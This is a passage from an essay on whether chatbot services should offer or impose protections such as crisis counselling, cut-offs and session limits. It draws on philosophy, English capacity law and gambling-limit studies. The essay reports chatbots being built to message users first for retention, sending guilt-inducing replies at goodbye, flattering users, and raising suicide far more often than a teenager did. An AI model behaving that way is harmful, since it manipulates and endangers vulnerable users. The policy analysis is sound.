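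*It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues for a legal duty of care. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Some companion chatbots send guilt-inducing replies when users say goodbye. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general told major developers that sycophantic outputs were "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's autonomy.

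A company with these incentives also designs the break reminder. It can make the "continue" button large and bright, or show the reminder so often that people close it without reading it. It can then say that it offered help and the user declined. This is a suspicion based on incentives, and someone would have to test a particular reminder to know whether it was designed to fail. But the suspicion weakens the libertarian paternalist's analogy of a cafeteria director who arranges the food for her customers' benefit.

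The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a broader version of this complaint in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). It was partly self-criticism, since Loewenstein had helped to develop asymmetric paternalism. They argued that research on measures to improve individual behaviour had drawn attention away from changes to the rules and incentives that everyone lives under, which suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation. One of their examples was BP's promotion of the personal carbon footprint.

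A rule against chatbots messaging teenagers first would leave Leo with less to manage in the evenings than a nightly reminder, which relies on him to change his own behavior. But Chater and Loewenstein's argument also raises a problem for session limits, because a cap restricts Leo without making the chatbot any easier to put down the next day.

Fear of lawsuits can also push a company to impose too much. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason for outside rules and testing of both offered and imposed measures.

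### The duty of care

A therapist who hears that a patient is planning suicide must do more than hand over a leaflet, and a teacher who hears it from a pupil has to tell someone. They have these duties because their roles invite confidences and let them foresee the harm, not because of a theory about how badly people reason. Companion chatbots also invite confidences, at any hour, and many people tell them things they have told nobody else.

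Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require chatbot companies to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable harms to minors", test for them and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards. It also cites an October 2026 rating by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, which called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. That is a failure to offer help properly, so by itself it is stronger evidence for requiring good offers of help than for imposing protection.

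Some mental health organisations want more protection. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services is sponsoring California's bill for crisis pauses and argues that chatbots are "not equipped to deliver appropriate care to people in crisis". Dohnány and colleagues more cautiously propose holding chatbots to clinicians' standards when companies explicitly market them as medical devices. Companies do not market general-purpose chatbots this way.

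Families have also campaigned for restrictions. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified for two California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, that include time limits and default settings for children. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators behind the bills, said these platforms "are designed to create dependency". The bills would also require companies to assess risks every year and act against sycophancy, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*.

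The comparison with clinicians has limits. A doctor knows the patient's name and history and can ask a colleague for a second opinion. A doctor must also accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't settle whether a company should restrict its users or change its chatbot.

### Restricting users or redesigning chatbots

The Raine case shows why the choice between limiting sessions and improving the chatbot's responses matters. According to Wicks's office, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. If that is right, a session limit would have shortened a dangerous conversation, whereas a better chatbot would have changed what Adam was told.

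Dohnány and colleagues want developers to test models on simulated patients and measure how much they flatter users or encourage attachment. They also suggest safeguards that tighten when a system detects signs of vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues call for training that accounts for more than a user's immediate satisfaction. Their results suggest that making the tone less warm or adding a label would not be enough.

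Retraining protects everyone who uses the model, including people no detector would flag, without anyone having to read Dana's messages or send her away. It is still an imposition, because it takes away flattery that users enjoy. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, so sycophancy seems more like soda, which people would miss, than like trans fats.

But soda drinkers know they are drinking soda, whereas participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as those who used the critical one. Someone who asks for an honest opinion and gets flattery has made a mistake a little like that of the man with the antifreeze. Conly's conditions therefore support retraining much more strongly than a general session limit. Retraining resembles the trans-fat ban in another way, since that ban changed what restaurants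 cooked with and left diners free to order.

Redesigning a chatbot can't prevent every harm, so a service still needs some way to step in when the chatbot fails. Dohnány and colleagues stress that nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned or test it on every possible conversation. Safety tests often use short exchanges, while real ones may go on for days, and filters that catch an explicit statement about suicide may miss a belief that grows slowly. Even a perfectly honest chatbot could be interesting enough to keep Leo up until two.

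### The verdict on Dana and Leo

Supporters of imposing protection would still intervene after Dana dismissed the hotline card. In their view, the chatbot should drop the companion persona, and a trained person should join the conversation within minutes, whether or not she agrees. That person should send help if they can't establish that she is safe. A forced pause that left her with a blank screen would be much harder to defend, since it might stop the chatting without making her safer.

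Conly's theory supports coercion less clearly if Dana is lucid and has wanted this for years, because coercion is supposed to serve her own goals. But a service that wrongly assumes her wish is settled can't correct the mistake later.

For Leo, the company should stop the chatbot from messaging him first or pressing him to keep chatting. It should also block his access at 11 p.m. on school nights, while keeping crisis help available and letting his mother change the hour. The company needn't wait for a month of reminders to fail before doing this. A teenager who is already asleep by then loses nothing, so this limit is easier to justify than a usage cap that also cuts into a Saturday afternoon.

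## The case for imposing only when choice is impaired or agreed in advance

A third view falls between these two. It allows a service to override a user's refusal only if something has impaired the user's choice or the user agreed beforehand to be overridden.

### Mill's bridge

The idea goes back to Mill's example of a traveller about to cross a damaged bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a public officer may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this takes away none of the traveller's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

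If the bridge is only risky, Mill lets the officer warn the traveller but not hold him, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. The exception for children covers Leo, at least in part. Dana, three hours into a conversation that may have deepened her despair, could well count as absorbed.

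The example fits Dana imperfectly, though. The officer keeps the traveller off the bridge, but a chatbot that stops replying does nothing to keep Dana from harming herself. The officer's reason for holding him, to find out what he knows and what he wants, does apply to Dana. A forced pause doesn't serve that purpose if nobody asks her anything.

### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Mill listed his exceptions without explaining how to tell who falls under them. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out a method in *Harm to Self* (1986).

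Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A perfectly voluntary choice would come from a competent adult who knows the facts, is under no pressure, has plenty of time to think, and is calm, rested, sober and free of pain. Hardly any real choice meets that description, and Feinberg does not want to permit interference with all the others. So he asks how voluntary a choice has to be before other people must leave it alone. The standard rises with the gravity and probability of the harm, and is higher still if the harm can't be undone.

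If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a bystander may tell him but may not grab the knife. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. He may be just as mistaken about the jam, but that mistake is trivial.

Conly abandoned the distinction between soft and hard paternalism because voluntariness comes in degrees. Feinberg agrees that it does but still draws a line, as courts do when they rule on whether a confession or a will was voluntary. He also denies that it is hard paternalism to demand more certainty that a choice is voluntary when the harm is grave, because a bystander who does so is checking that the person really made it. Feinberg does rule out demanding more certainty because the person's goal seems foolish, since that imposes the bystander's own values.

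The standard is very high for Dana because death is as grave as any harm and irreversible. Two sentences and a dismissed hotline card don't show that she meets it. Feinberg thinks people end their lives for such varied reasons that the intention alone is no evidence of how voluntary the choice is. The gravity and finality of the harm are enough to justify stopping to ask, so a service can step in without assuming that Dana is mentally ill.

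The same reasoning limits how long the restriction may last. Feinberg allows interference only while her choice falls well short of voluntary, or while someone is finding out whether it does. Twenty minutes with a trained person serves that purpose, but a week's lockout doesn't, because by the third day nobody is still assessing whether her choice is voluntary. To keep the restriction going, someone would need evidence that she was still impaired, and would have to keep checking.

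Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, objects that this protection becomes absolute once a choice is voluntary enough, however terrible the harm and however slight the interference, which he calls fanaticism. If a ten-minute delay would save a lucid person's life, he sees no good reason to forbid the delay. Feinberg would already allow the ten minutes for checking, so in practice they disagree only about what may happen after Dana has shown that she is lucid. Arneson also points out that Feinberg was writing about criminal law and never quite settled how far the same limits bind private individuals, so applying Feinberg's account to a company requires further argument.

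### The capacity test

Feinberg left the details of testing for impaired choice to others. England and Wales have a test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions about people who may be unable to decide for themselves.

The Act starts from a presumption that a person has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. An unwise decision is not enough to rebut it. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary, leaves them unable to do at least one of four things:

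- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, if only for a short time
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means

The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so someone may be able to choose their lunch but not to refuse surgery, or may be unable to refuse surgery on Thursday night but able to on Friday.

Suppose the question is whether Dana has the capacity to refuse to talk to a counsellor tonight. She writes clearly, so she can communicate, and she seems to follow what the chatbot tells her. But she may be unable to weigh what she knows. For example, she may know that her mood lifted last spring and still be unable to take that into account at two in the morning.

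The Act requires people to take all practicable steps to help Dana decide before they treat her as unable to. Guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England, lists reducing a person's distress as one way to help, and warns against trying to persuade or coerce them into a particular decision. A chatbot could stop playing its character, slow the conversation and explain what a counsellor would do. If that left Dana able to weigh the choice, there might be no reason to impose an intervention.

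Anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. Under the principle of the less restrictive alternative, they must also consider whether they could achieve their purpose "as effectively" in a way that restricts the person less. A hotline card would restrict Dana less than a counsellor joining the chat, but she has already dismissed one, so a second card probably wouldn't be as effective. The counsellor would restrict her much less than police at her door.

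The Act allows physical restraint only if the person using it reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm, and only if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Under Feinberg's scale, Dana's choice must meet a higher standard as the danger grows. The Act's proportionality rule limits what others may do to her when the danger is small.

A chatbot company can borrow this method but gets no authority from it. The barrister Ruck Keene (2025), in *Person-specific determinations*, stresses that the Act gives nobody a power or a duty to act. It protects people from liability for giving someone care or treatment if they took reasonable steps to check the person's capacity and reasonably believed the person lacked it.

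### Why a 15-year-old is not an 8-year-old

The middle view permits interference when a decision is defective in some way, and inexperience can be such a defect. The philosopher C. L. Ten makes this point in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, another name for soft paternalism. He argues that very young children in particular lack the knowledge and the emotional and intellectual development needed for meaningful choice.

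That reason weakens as children get older. An 8-year-old who wants to chat all night can't picture how she will feel by Friday. Leo knows that feeling from experience. He may still give it too little weight, but he understands the trade-off, and he can recover from a bad week of sleep. On Feinberg's scale, he therefore needs much less maturity to decide his own bedtime than to refuse help in a suicidal crisis. If Leo wrote Dana's two sentences, the service should act faster for him than it would for her.

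English law has a similar gradient. Almost none of the powers in the 2005 Act apply to anyone under 16, but since the *Gillick* case in 1985 the courts have accepted that a younger child who fully understands a proposed treatment can consent to it. The *Mental Health Act 2025* became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), and it also grades by age. Under the Act, a detained patient has a "nominated person" to represent their interests. Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act* explains that patients aged 16 or over may have a nominated person as young as 16, but a younger patient's must be an adult.

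### Binding oneself in advance

Nobody has to decide whether Dana is impaired if she has already agreed to the measure. The usual example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Feinberg's everyday example is a guest with a drinking problem who asks the host beforehand to pour no more than two drinks, whatever the guest says later.

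Psychiatrists call such arrangements Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives. An ordinary psychiatric advance directive records how a person wants to be treated in a future crisis, and the person can write it alone. With a self-binding directive, the patient and a member of the treatment team agree in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and the patient can't revoke the agreement during the crisis it covers, according to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. The Netherlands has had legal rules for self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few people there have completed one.

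England and Wales have taken a gentler approach in the *Mental Health Act 2025*, which lets people write an "advance choice document" setting out their decisions, wishes or feelings about future mental health care. The document applies when they lack capacity or competence, so it does not provide a way to override a competent refusal. The provision was not yet in force in May 2026, and Camden Council, in its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*, does not expect substantial changes under the Act before 2027.

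Many people who might need a self-binding directive like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed explanations from 565 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Eighty-two percent endorsed such directives, and 89% of the endorsers said one reason was that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." The respondents were mostly white British and well educated, and only about 6% of the charity mailing list completed the survey, so the 82% may not hold for everyone with the condition. Still, more than a third had been detained against their will at least once, so they knew from experience what such a directive could involve.

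A chatbot user can agree in advance to measures such as a midnight cut-off or letting the service message a contact in a crisis. Gamblers do something similar when they ban themselves from betting sites. These measures need less justification than forced medication because they restrict people far less.

### Which Dana decides?

Suppose Dana switched on two chatbot settings one afternoon a month ago. One stops the chatbot from replying after midnight, and she can't change it until morning. The other has the service message her sister if Dana writes that she wants to die. Tonight she wants to turn both off.

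Feinberg would ask which of her two choices was more voluntary. If she is exhausted and despairing tonight, the service should follow the settings she chose on Sunday. If she chose them in a fit of self-disgust and is calm now, it should follow tonight's choice. A service could prevent some of these rash commitments by asking her to confirm the settings a few days later.

The case is harder if she was clear-headed both times. Feinberg sides with the earlier choice, provided she expressly gave up the right to change her mind. He argues that both choices belong to the same person, and that someone who can't bind her own future has less control over her life. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and signs them over to the peasants in advance. The young man makes his wife promise not to release him if he loses his ideals.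 Years later he loses them and asks to be released. Feinberg thinks his wife must refuse, because this is the change the young man was guarding against.

Critics reply that a person whose values have changed that deeply is in some sense someone else, and shouldn't be bound by the earlier person's decision. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* raises the more practical objection that such contracts usually take effect while the patient is probably still legally competent. Whoever enforces one is then overriding a competent refusal because of an older agreement.

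This is tolerable for the midnight cut-off, because it lasts only until morning and Dana can cancel it then, when she is calm. A limit she could never cancel would be much harder to defend. A one-day waiting period is a decent compromise, because if she still wants to cancel after a day, she probably means it.

The message to her sister needs more care because nobody can unsend it. Dana may have learned since that Sunday, for instance, that her sister now lives with a man Dana is afraid of. If so, her earlier consent didn't cover tonight's situation, and the service should turn to another contact or a counsellor. A "don't tell her" with no new reason behind it doesn't undo that consent, because Dana probably expected to say it when she chose the setting.

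Neither setting should ever stop Dana from getting help she asks for. Feinberg discusses a real case, reported by a doctor, of a paralysed farmer who had refused, while lucid, to go back on a ventilator. When his lungs failed again and lack of oxygen had confused him, he asked for it, and his sons wanted the doctors to hold him to his earlier refusal. Feinberg thinks the doctors should have given him the ventilator, because they could act differently next time if that was a mistake, but could not undo his death. He adds that if the same cycle repeated and the farmer, when lucid, asked them to disregard his next plea, they should eventually honour that request. The rule for a chatbot is simpler, since the cut-off must always let Dana reach a person if she asks for someone to talk to, even at half past twelve.

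Precommitment also has drawbacks she might not foresee. The cut-off would have ended tonight's conversation after an hour. She might then have gone to sleep, or she might have spent the next two hours alone with the same thoughts and never written the two sentences that could have alerted someone.

### Judging capacity from a transcript

Clinicians judge capacity by asking questions, listening to the answers and trying again in simpler words. A chatbot service has only what Dana typed, and someone who can't weigh information may still write clearly. New Law Journal's *Presumption of capacity reaffirmed* (2025) describes a judge's finding that a woman had capacity to conduct her case, even though her behaviour was challenging and the expert evidence, too, was based on documents. Strange or difficult messages are therefore a poor basis for deciding that someone can't choose.

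A service can also easily test someone's capacity for the wrong decision. Dana may be able to decide whether to keep chatting but unable to decide whether to refuse a counsellor, and it may be unclear whether she can decide whether to live. If a service asks only whether she "has capacity", it hasn't specified which decision it is assessing.

The best reply is that software should only detect reasons to question whether a user's choice is impaired, then bring in a person to make that judgment. This requires much less of the software, but it still depends on how often the software identifies the right users and whether someone is available in the middle of the night.

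### Suicide and the Catch-22

If Feinberg is right, a service can't treat a user's wish to die as proof of incapacity and needs independent evidence of impairment. He discusses *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, a play in which a paralysed sculptor, Mr Harrison, asks to die and his doctor treats the request itself as evidence that depression has ruined his judgement. By that logic, an unhappy person can't validly choose death and a happy one never would, so no argument Harrison makes could succeed. Feinberg likens this to Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*.

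According to *Capacity and suicide*, a barrister's analysis from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the English courts accept that a person can have the capacity to end their own life, but the presumption of capacity doesn't replace an assessment. In a case against Ukraine, the European Court of Human Rights found that doctors had violated a patient's right to life by taking his refusals of treatment at face value even though he showed signs of mental disorder. In an emergency with little information, the threshold for concluding that someone lacks capacity is low, and professionals must be willing to reconsider as they get more time. This approach is close to Feinberg's brief interference followed by an honest check.

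However, the check may not give a clear answer. *Capacity decisions to end ones own life and the Terminally Ill Adults* (2025), a legal presentation, argues that nobody can give a person the relevant information in the usual way, because nobody experiences not living. If so, nobody can assess in the usual way whether Dana understands and weighs that information. The middle view then risks becoming hard paternalism in practice, because no suicidal person could ever be shown to meet its standard.

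Feinberg accepts something like that for contracts to become a slave. He suggests that tests of voluntariness would be so fallible that the state may presume every such contract nonvoluntary. His rejection of Harrison's Catch-22 suggests that he would resist the same shortcut for suicide. For most of the night, a defender of the middle view can avoid the problem by asking whether Dana can weigh an offer of help. A counsellor can find that out without first settling whether anyone can rationally choose to die.

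In English mental health law, the urgent question is whether a patient is at real and immediate risk of suicide, and doctors can sometimes detain a patient who still has capacity. So on suicide, the law gives capacity less weight than the middle view does. That counts against treating capacity as the only test, though it doesn't show that the law is right.

Services can also use a person's capacity as an excuse for doing nothing. People in distress told an official review of mental health law that services had turned them away with the words "you have capacity, and it's your choice what you do". A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it logged Dana's dismissal of the hotline card as a competent refusal and did nothing more. Even if she is lucid, and the service therefore has no reason to override her, it still has good reason to keep offering help.

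### When "vulnerable" becomes a label

Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds raised a different worry in *Vulnerability* (2014), a collection of philosophical essays. Calling people vulnerable can invite stereotyping and unwarranted paternalism, and measures meant to protect them can leave them worse off. If a service flags Dana's account as vulnerable after tonight, it might treat her as fragile for years, interrupting her when she asks about a sad novel or taking her complaints about the service less seriously.

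Some disability rights advocates go further. The United Nations committee on disability rights does not accept that anyone's capacity to decide can be impaired, and wants to abolish involuntary treatment, according to Gergel and colleagues. Their survey is partly a reply, since most respondents said illness did impair their decisions and wanted others to act on that. But this majority can't consent on behalf of the 65 people who rejected self-binding directives, 40% of whom said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

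The 2005 Act forbids inferring a lack of capacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might prompt unjustified assumptions. A chatbot following this rule would assess Dana's capacity from tonight's conversation and not carry that judgement into later ones. A diagnosis, if she has one, might be a reason to ask her a question sooner, but it could never be enough to show that she lacks capacity. This safeguard eases the worry without removing it, because a company that fears lawsuits has a motive to keep the mark on her account.

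### What the middle view asks of Dana and Leo

The chatbot should tell Dana plainly that it is bringing in a trained counsellor, and she shouldn't be able to refuse that first contact. Supporters of imposing protection would do the same, but on the middle view the counsellor is there to assess her state and help her think, and the interference has to end if she proves able to decide. If she can't weigh what the counsellor tells her, or the danger is too immediate to find out whether she can, the counsellor should send the least intrusive help likely to work. The counsellor should turn to any contact she chose in advance before the police, if that person can reach her in time. If she is lucid and still refuses, the service should leave the conversation open and keep offering help. That could mean letting her die, which is the hardest part of this view to accept.

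Leo should start by setting his own limit, on a weekend afternoon with his mother in the room. He might pick 11:30 p.m., with any change to the limit taking effect only the next day. If he keeps raising it at midnight, or is still exhausted after a month, his mother can lock the limit. For an 8-year-old, she would lock it from the start. Unlike an 11 p.m. block a company could impose on every teenager, this arrangement needs an attentive parent, and some of the teenagers who sleep worst don't have one.

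## Do limits work better when they are compulsory? Evidence from gambling

Gambling companies have let customers set limits like Leo's since at least the 2000s. Some companies and governments have also imposed breaks, monthly caps and bans that players can't lift. Online gambling accounts record every bet, so researchers can see what people did after a limit instead of relying on what they say. But the companies own those records, and most companies earn less when a limit works.

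### Limits that players choose

Few gamblers set a limit without being prompted. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 players, of whom only 1.31% used a limit. It also describes an attempt to get more people to set limits among about 25,000 users of Australian betting sites. Of those who received a message about limits, 0.71% set one, compared with 0.08% of those who did not.

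Asking new customers to set a limit works much better. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 people in Finland who had just joined a gambling site and mainly played online slots. The site randomly assigned them to see a prompt at registration, before the first deposit, after the first deposit, or not at all. Of those assigned a prompt at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 39% for a prompt before the first deposit, 22% for one after it, and 6.5% for no prompt.

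Yet over 90 days, the prompts made no difference to losses. Between 77% and 81% of each group lost money, and those who lost money in the prompted groups lost about as much as those who lost money without prompts. The same was true of the most active tenth of players.

One likely reason is that players could choose any amount and could raise or remove the limit after a seven-day wait, as between 29% and 41% of those who set one did. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the people who most needed a limit declined it, lifted it or set it too high. The study tested the prompt rather than the limit itself, so a binding limit of a sensible size might still have worked. The researchers also couldn't see what people spent on other sites.

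The site's operator, Paf, paid for Ivanova's doctoral post, and a research council belonging to the Swedish state operator Svenska Spel paid for Magnusson's. Their disappointing result doesn't clearly go against the funders' interests, since operators lose no revenue from a tool that doesn't reduce gamblers' losses.

The amounts shown on the screen also affect the limits people set. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, ran a trial with the betting company bet365. GambleAware, a charity that relied mainly on donations from the gambling industry, paid for it. The team invited 45,000 existing customers without a deposit limit to set one, and 1,731 did. Some of these saw the usual menu, which included very high amounts, while others saw lower amounts or an empty box. Those who weren't shown the high amounts set limits about 45% lower.

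Average deposits over the next 30 days were £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the lower one and £361 with the empty box. These differences were not statistically significant, but the trial had so few people that it could easily have missed a real effect.

In a later online experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team asked 2,114 British adults to choose a limit without gambling. Those who could leave the box empty chose £77 on average if they filled it in, and those who had to fill it in chose £80. The average was £62 when the box already contained £50 that people could change, and £57 when changing it took an extra step. Compulsion made the 10% who would have left the box empty choose a limit, but suggesting an amount did more to lower the limits people chose.

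Precommitment did worse in a second trial with real gamblers. The Behavioural Insights Team (2021) added commitment devices, which discourage people from going back on their intentions, to the process of setting a deposit limit. Deposits didn't change significantly, and fewer people seemed to set a limit. If chatbot users react the same way, a midnight cut-off that Dana can't reverse until morning may protect her better than a reversible one, but fewer people like her will switch it on.

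### Messages and phone calls

Pop-up messages are gambling's equivalent of break reminders, and most players ignore them. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, describe an earlier study of about 50,000 online gamblers. A pop-up appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row, and fewer than 1% of the players who saw it stopped. A redesigned message told players how their gambling compared with other people's and recommended setting a limit. More than twice as many players stopped after seeing the new message, but they were still fewer than 2%.

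With support from Germany's health ministry, researchers in Bremen and Hamburg reviewed 42 publications. They too concluded that pop-ups have slight positive effects. In the University of Bremen's *Online Gambling*, they recommend using pop-ups anyway because they are efficient, but put more weight on binding money limits and central exclusion schemes.

A phone call has a much larger effect. Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, contacts heavy spenders and encourages them to think about their gambling. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial of these contacts with 1,003 players in each group. It measured theoretical loss, the amount a player would lose on average given their bets and the house's advantage, so that luck didn't distort the results. Over a year, theoretical loss fell by 30% among players the company called, 13% among those it sent a letter, and 7%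 among those it didn't contact.

The published graph covers only the 596 players in each group who fitted the trial's protocol, so the effect on everyone the company tried to reach may be smaller. Still, the call was an offer, because players could hang up and were free to gamble afterwards. The weak results for pop-ups therefore don't show that offers in general have weak effects, though a call from a trained person costs far more than a pop-up.

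### Forced breaks

Early research on forced breaks was discouraging. In a laboratory experiment, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, and those who then had to wait eight minutes reported more craving than those who waited three minutes or not at all. A 2019 study followed 7,190 players on Norwegian gambling terminals, which imposed a 90-second break after an hour of play. The interrupted players spent more over the next 24 hours than similar players who had quit just before reaching an hour.

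Neither result is strong. The students had no money at stake, and people who play for a full hour are probably heavier gamblers than people who stop before then.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) ran a much better test in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. They used Norsk Tipping's website, which already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. They randomly assigned 21,129 players to different versions of the break and recorded almost 157,000 breaks in five weeks. The table covers the three versions that differed only in length. Its last column compares the hour after players resumed with the hour before the break.

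| Length of forced break | Median further wait before playing again | A quarter waited at least | Median change in money bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes | −17% |

Half the players were gambling again little more than half a minute after a 90-second break ended. With a 15-minute break, half stayed away for more than 21 minutes, including the break itself, and a quarter stayed away for nearly an hour or more.

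Players also did not seem to make up for lost time. They bet about a fifth less after every kind of break, probably because an hour of unusually heavy betting tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Players returned later after longer breaks, but the length of the break did not change how much they bet. Telling them how much they had won or lost that day had no clear effect, whereas a log-out button on the break screen lengthened their absence by about 24%.

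Everyone in the trial had a forced break of some length. Long breaks interrupted gambling better than short ones, but we can't tell from the trial whether a short forced break is better than a reminder.

In a follow-up, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) studied 12,510 players who had been given mandatory breaks both before and during the trial. The 15-minute break had the largest proportional effect on players who normally returned quickly. Most of the effect disappeared once the company restored the 90-second break. Only players who had gone through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited 60% to 66% longer than before to resume play.

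About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet with Norsk Tipping after the trial, so the longer breaks didn't make customers leave. Some may have spent the 15 minutes on another site, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did.

Temporarily blocking players on several British casino sites had a similar short-lived effect. From August 2021, the operator SkillOnNet stopped anyone who made ten deposits in a day from playing or depositing for 60 minutes. Auer and Griffiths compared the 27 days after the change with 27 days before it, using records from 2,021 players. The share who deposited again that day fell from 73% to 32%, and the share who bet again fell from nearly 100% to 55%.

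The next day, however, 71% of the blocked players bet, compared with 66% of similar players before the change. Weeks later, the amounts people deposited or bet did not differ significantly. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. It is also unclear whether the block drove players away, because the paper's results and discussion sections give the same two figures but swap the periods they refer to.

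The operators supplied the data for all the Norwegian and British account studies. Michael Auer, who worked on each of them, is employed by neccton, which makes player-protection software for gambling companies. These ties are a reason to want independent replications, although the researchers did report that most of the effects faded.

### Caps on losses and deposits

A monthly cap can stop someone betting for weeks, whereas a break only delays the next bet. Norway can enforce a cap fairly easily because two companies hold a monopoly on legal gambling, most of which is run by Norsk Tipping. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Norsk Tipping's customers can lose at most 20,000 kroner a month, about €1,700. Online casino games have tighter caps of 4,000 kroner a day and 7,500 a month. Players must also set their own limit before they start,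 and the average is 3,600 kroner a month, according to Gaming Intelligence.

Gambling problems in Norway have halved, according to a University of Bergen survey described in *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy* (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health). But Norway also blocked more payments to foreign gambling sites and restricted advertising, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the loss limits.

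Most customers seem to accept the limits. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* summarises a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping players, in which four-fifths viewed the overall limit favourably and very few said they played elsewhere after reaching it. However, a survey of a company's customers misses people who have left, and some who stayed may not have wanted to admit using illegal sites.

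The Norwegian regulator's figures are also fairly reassuring. About 3.8% of Norwegians, or 169,000 people, bet with a foreign company in 2024, and the number had fallen (SBC News, 2025). The regulator still worries that people who reach their limit will turn to illegal operators (SBC News, *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand*, 2026). Norway also blocks payments, so its experience doesn't show what players would do if switching were easy.

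Since July 2021, German law has generally limited players to deposits of €1,000 a month across all licensed gambling sites combined, though some can get a higher limit by proving they can afford it. A central database called LUGAS adds up each player's deposits. By 2025 it covered more than 60 companies and about five million players, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026).

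It is still unclear whether the cap reduces harm. The German states' interim evaluation, *Zwischenbericht zur Evaluation GlüStV 2021*, covers the period to November 2023 and concludes that it was too early to tell. Sports betting companies had been slow to connect to the database, and many had challenged the limit rules in court. The states' expert advisers thought €1,000 was clearly too high, because people with gambling disorders spend much less than that on average.

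An older cap had the same weakness. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, studied deposit limits that the betting company bwin imposed on its customers. Over two years, only 160 of about 47,000 people went over the limits, and those 160 people's gambling was slightly worse afterwards. A cap that applies to everyone has to be high enough for people who can afford to play, so it may be too high to protect the rest. *One size does not fit all* therefore suggests loss limits based on income.

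In July 2026 Germany relaxed another limit, letting companies raise the maximum stake on online slots from €1 to €5 for players who have never been on the national exclusion register. According to a calculation in an open letter on the website of Glücksspielsucht NRW (2026), an organisation that works on gambling addiction, a player could now typically use up the monthly €1,000 in a little over two hours. The regulator expects a final evaluation of the law at the end of 2026, as reported in SoloAzar's *GGL Chief Defends 2021 Gambling Treaty at University of Hohenheim Symposium* (2026).

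Gambling companies say the restrictions push customers to unlicensed sites, and several organisations estimate that licensed sites have less than half of the online market. SBC News' *GGL places advertising impacts at the frontline of its 2026 study* (2024) reports one economist's estimate that only 50.7% of German gamblers used licensed companies in March 2023. But he traced the shift to unlicensed sites to January 2019, more than two years before the cap.

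The regulator's own research, which included a survey of 2,000 online gamblers, found that estimates depend heavily on the method, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report*. None of these figures separates the effect of the deposit cap from the effects of stake limits, taxes or better odds elsewhere.

The case for a low cap may be stronger for young adults. In 2022, Svenska Spel capped deposits by its 18- and 19-year-old customers at 1,000 kronor (about €88) a month. Marionneau and colleagues report that, by the company's own estimate, the share of these customers who gamble in a potentially harmful way has since fallen from 9% to 3%. An outside researcher would need to confirm this drop and check whether the customers had moved their betting elsewhere.

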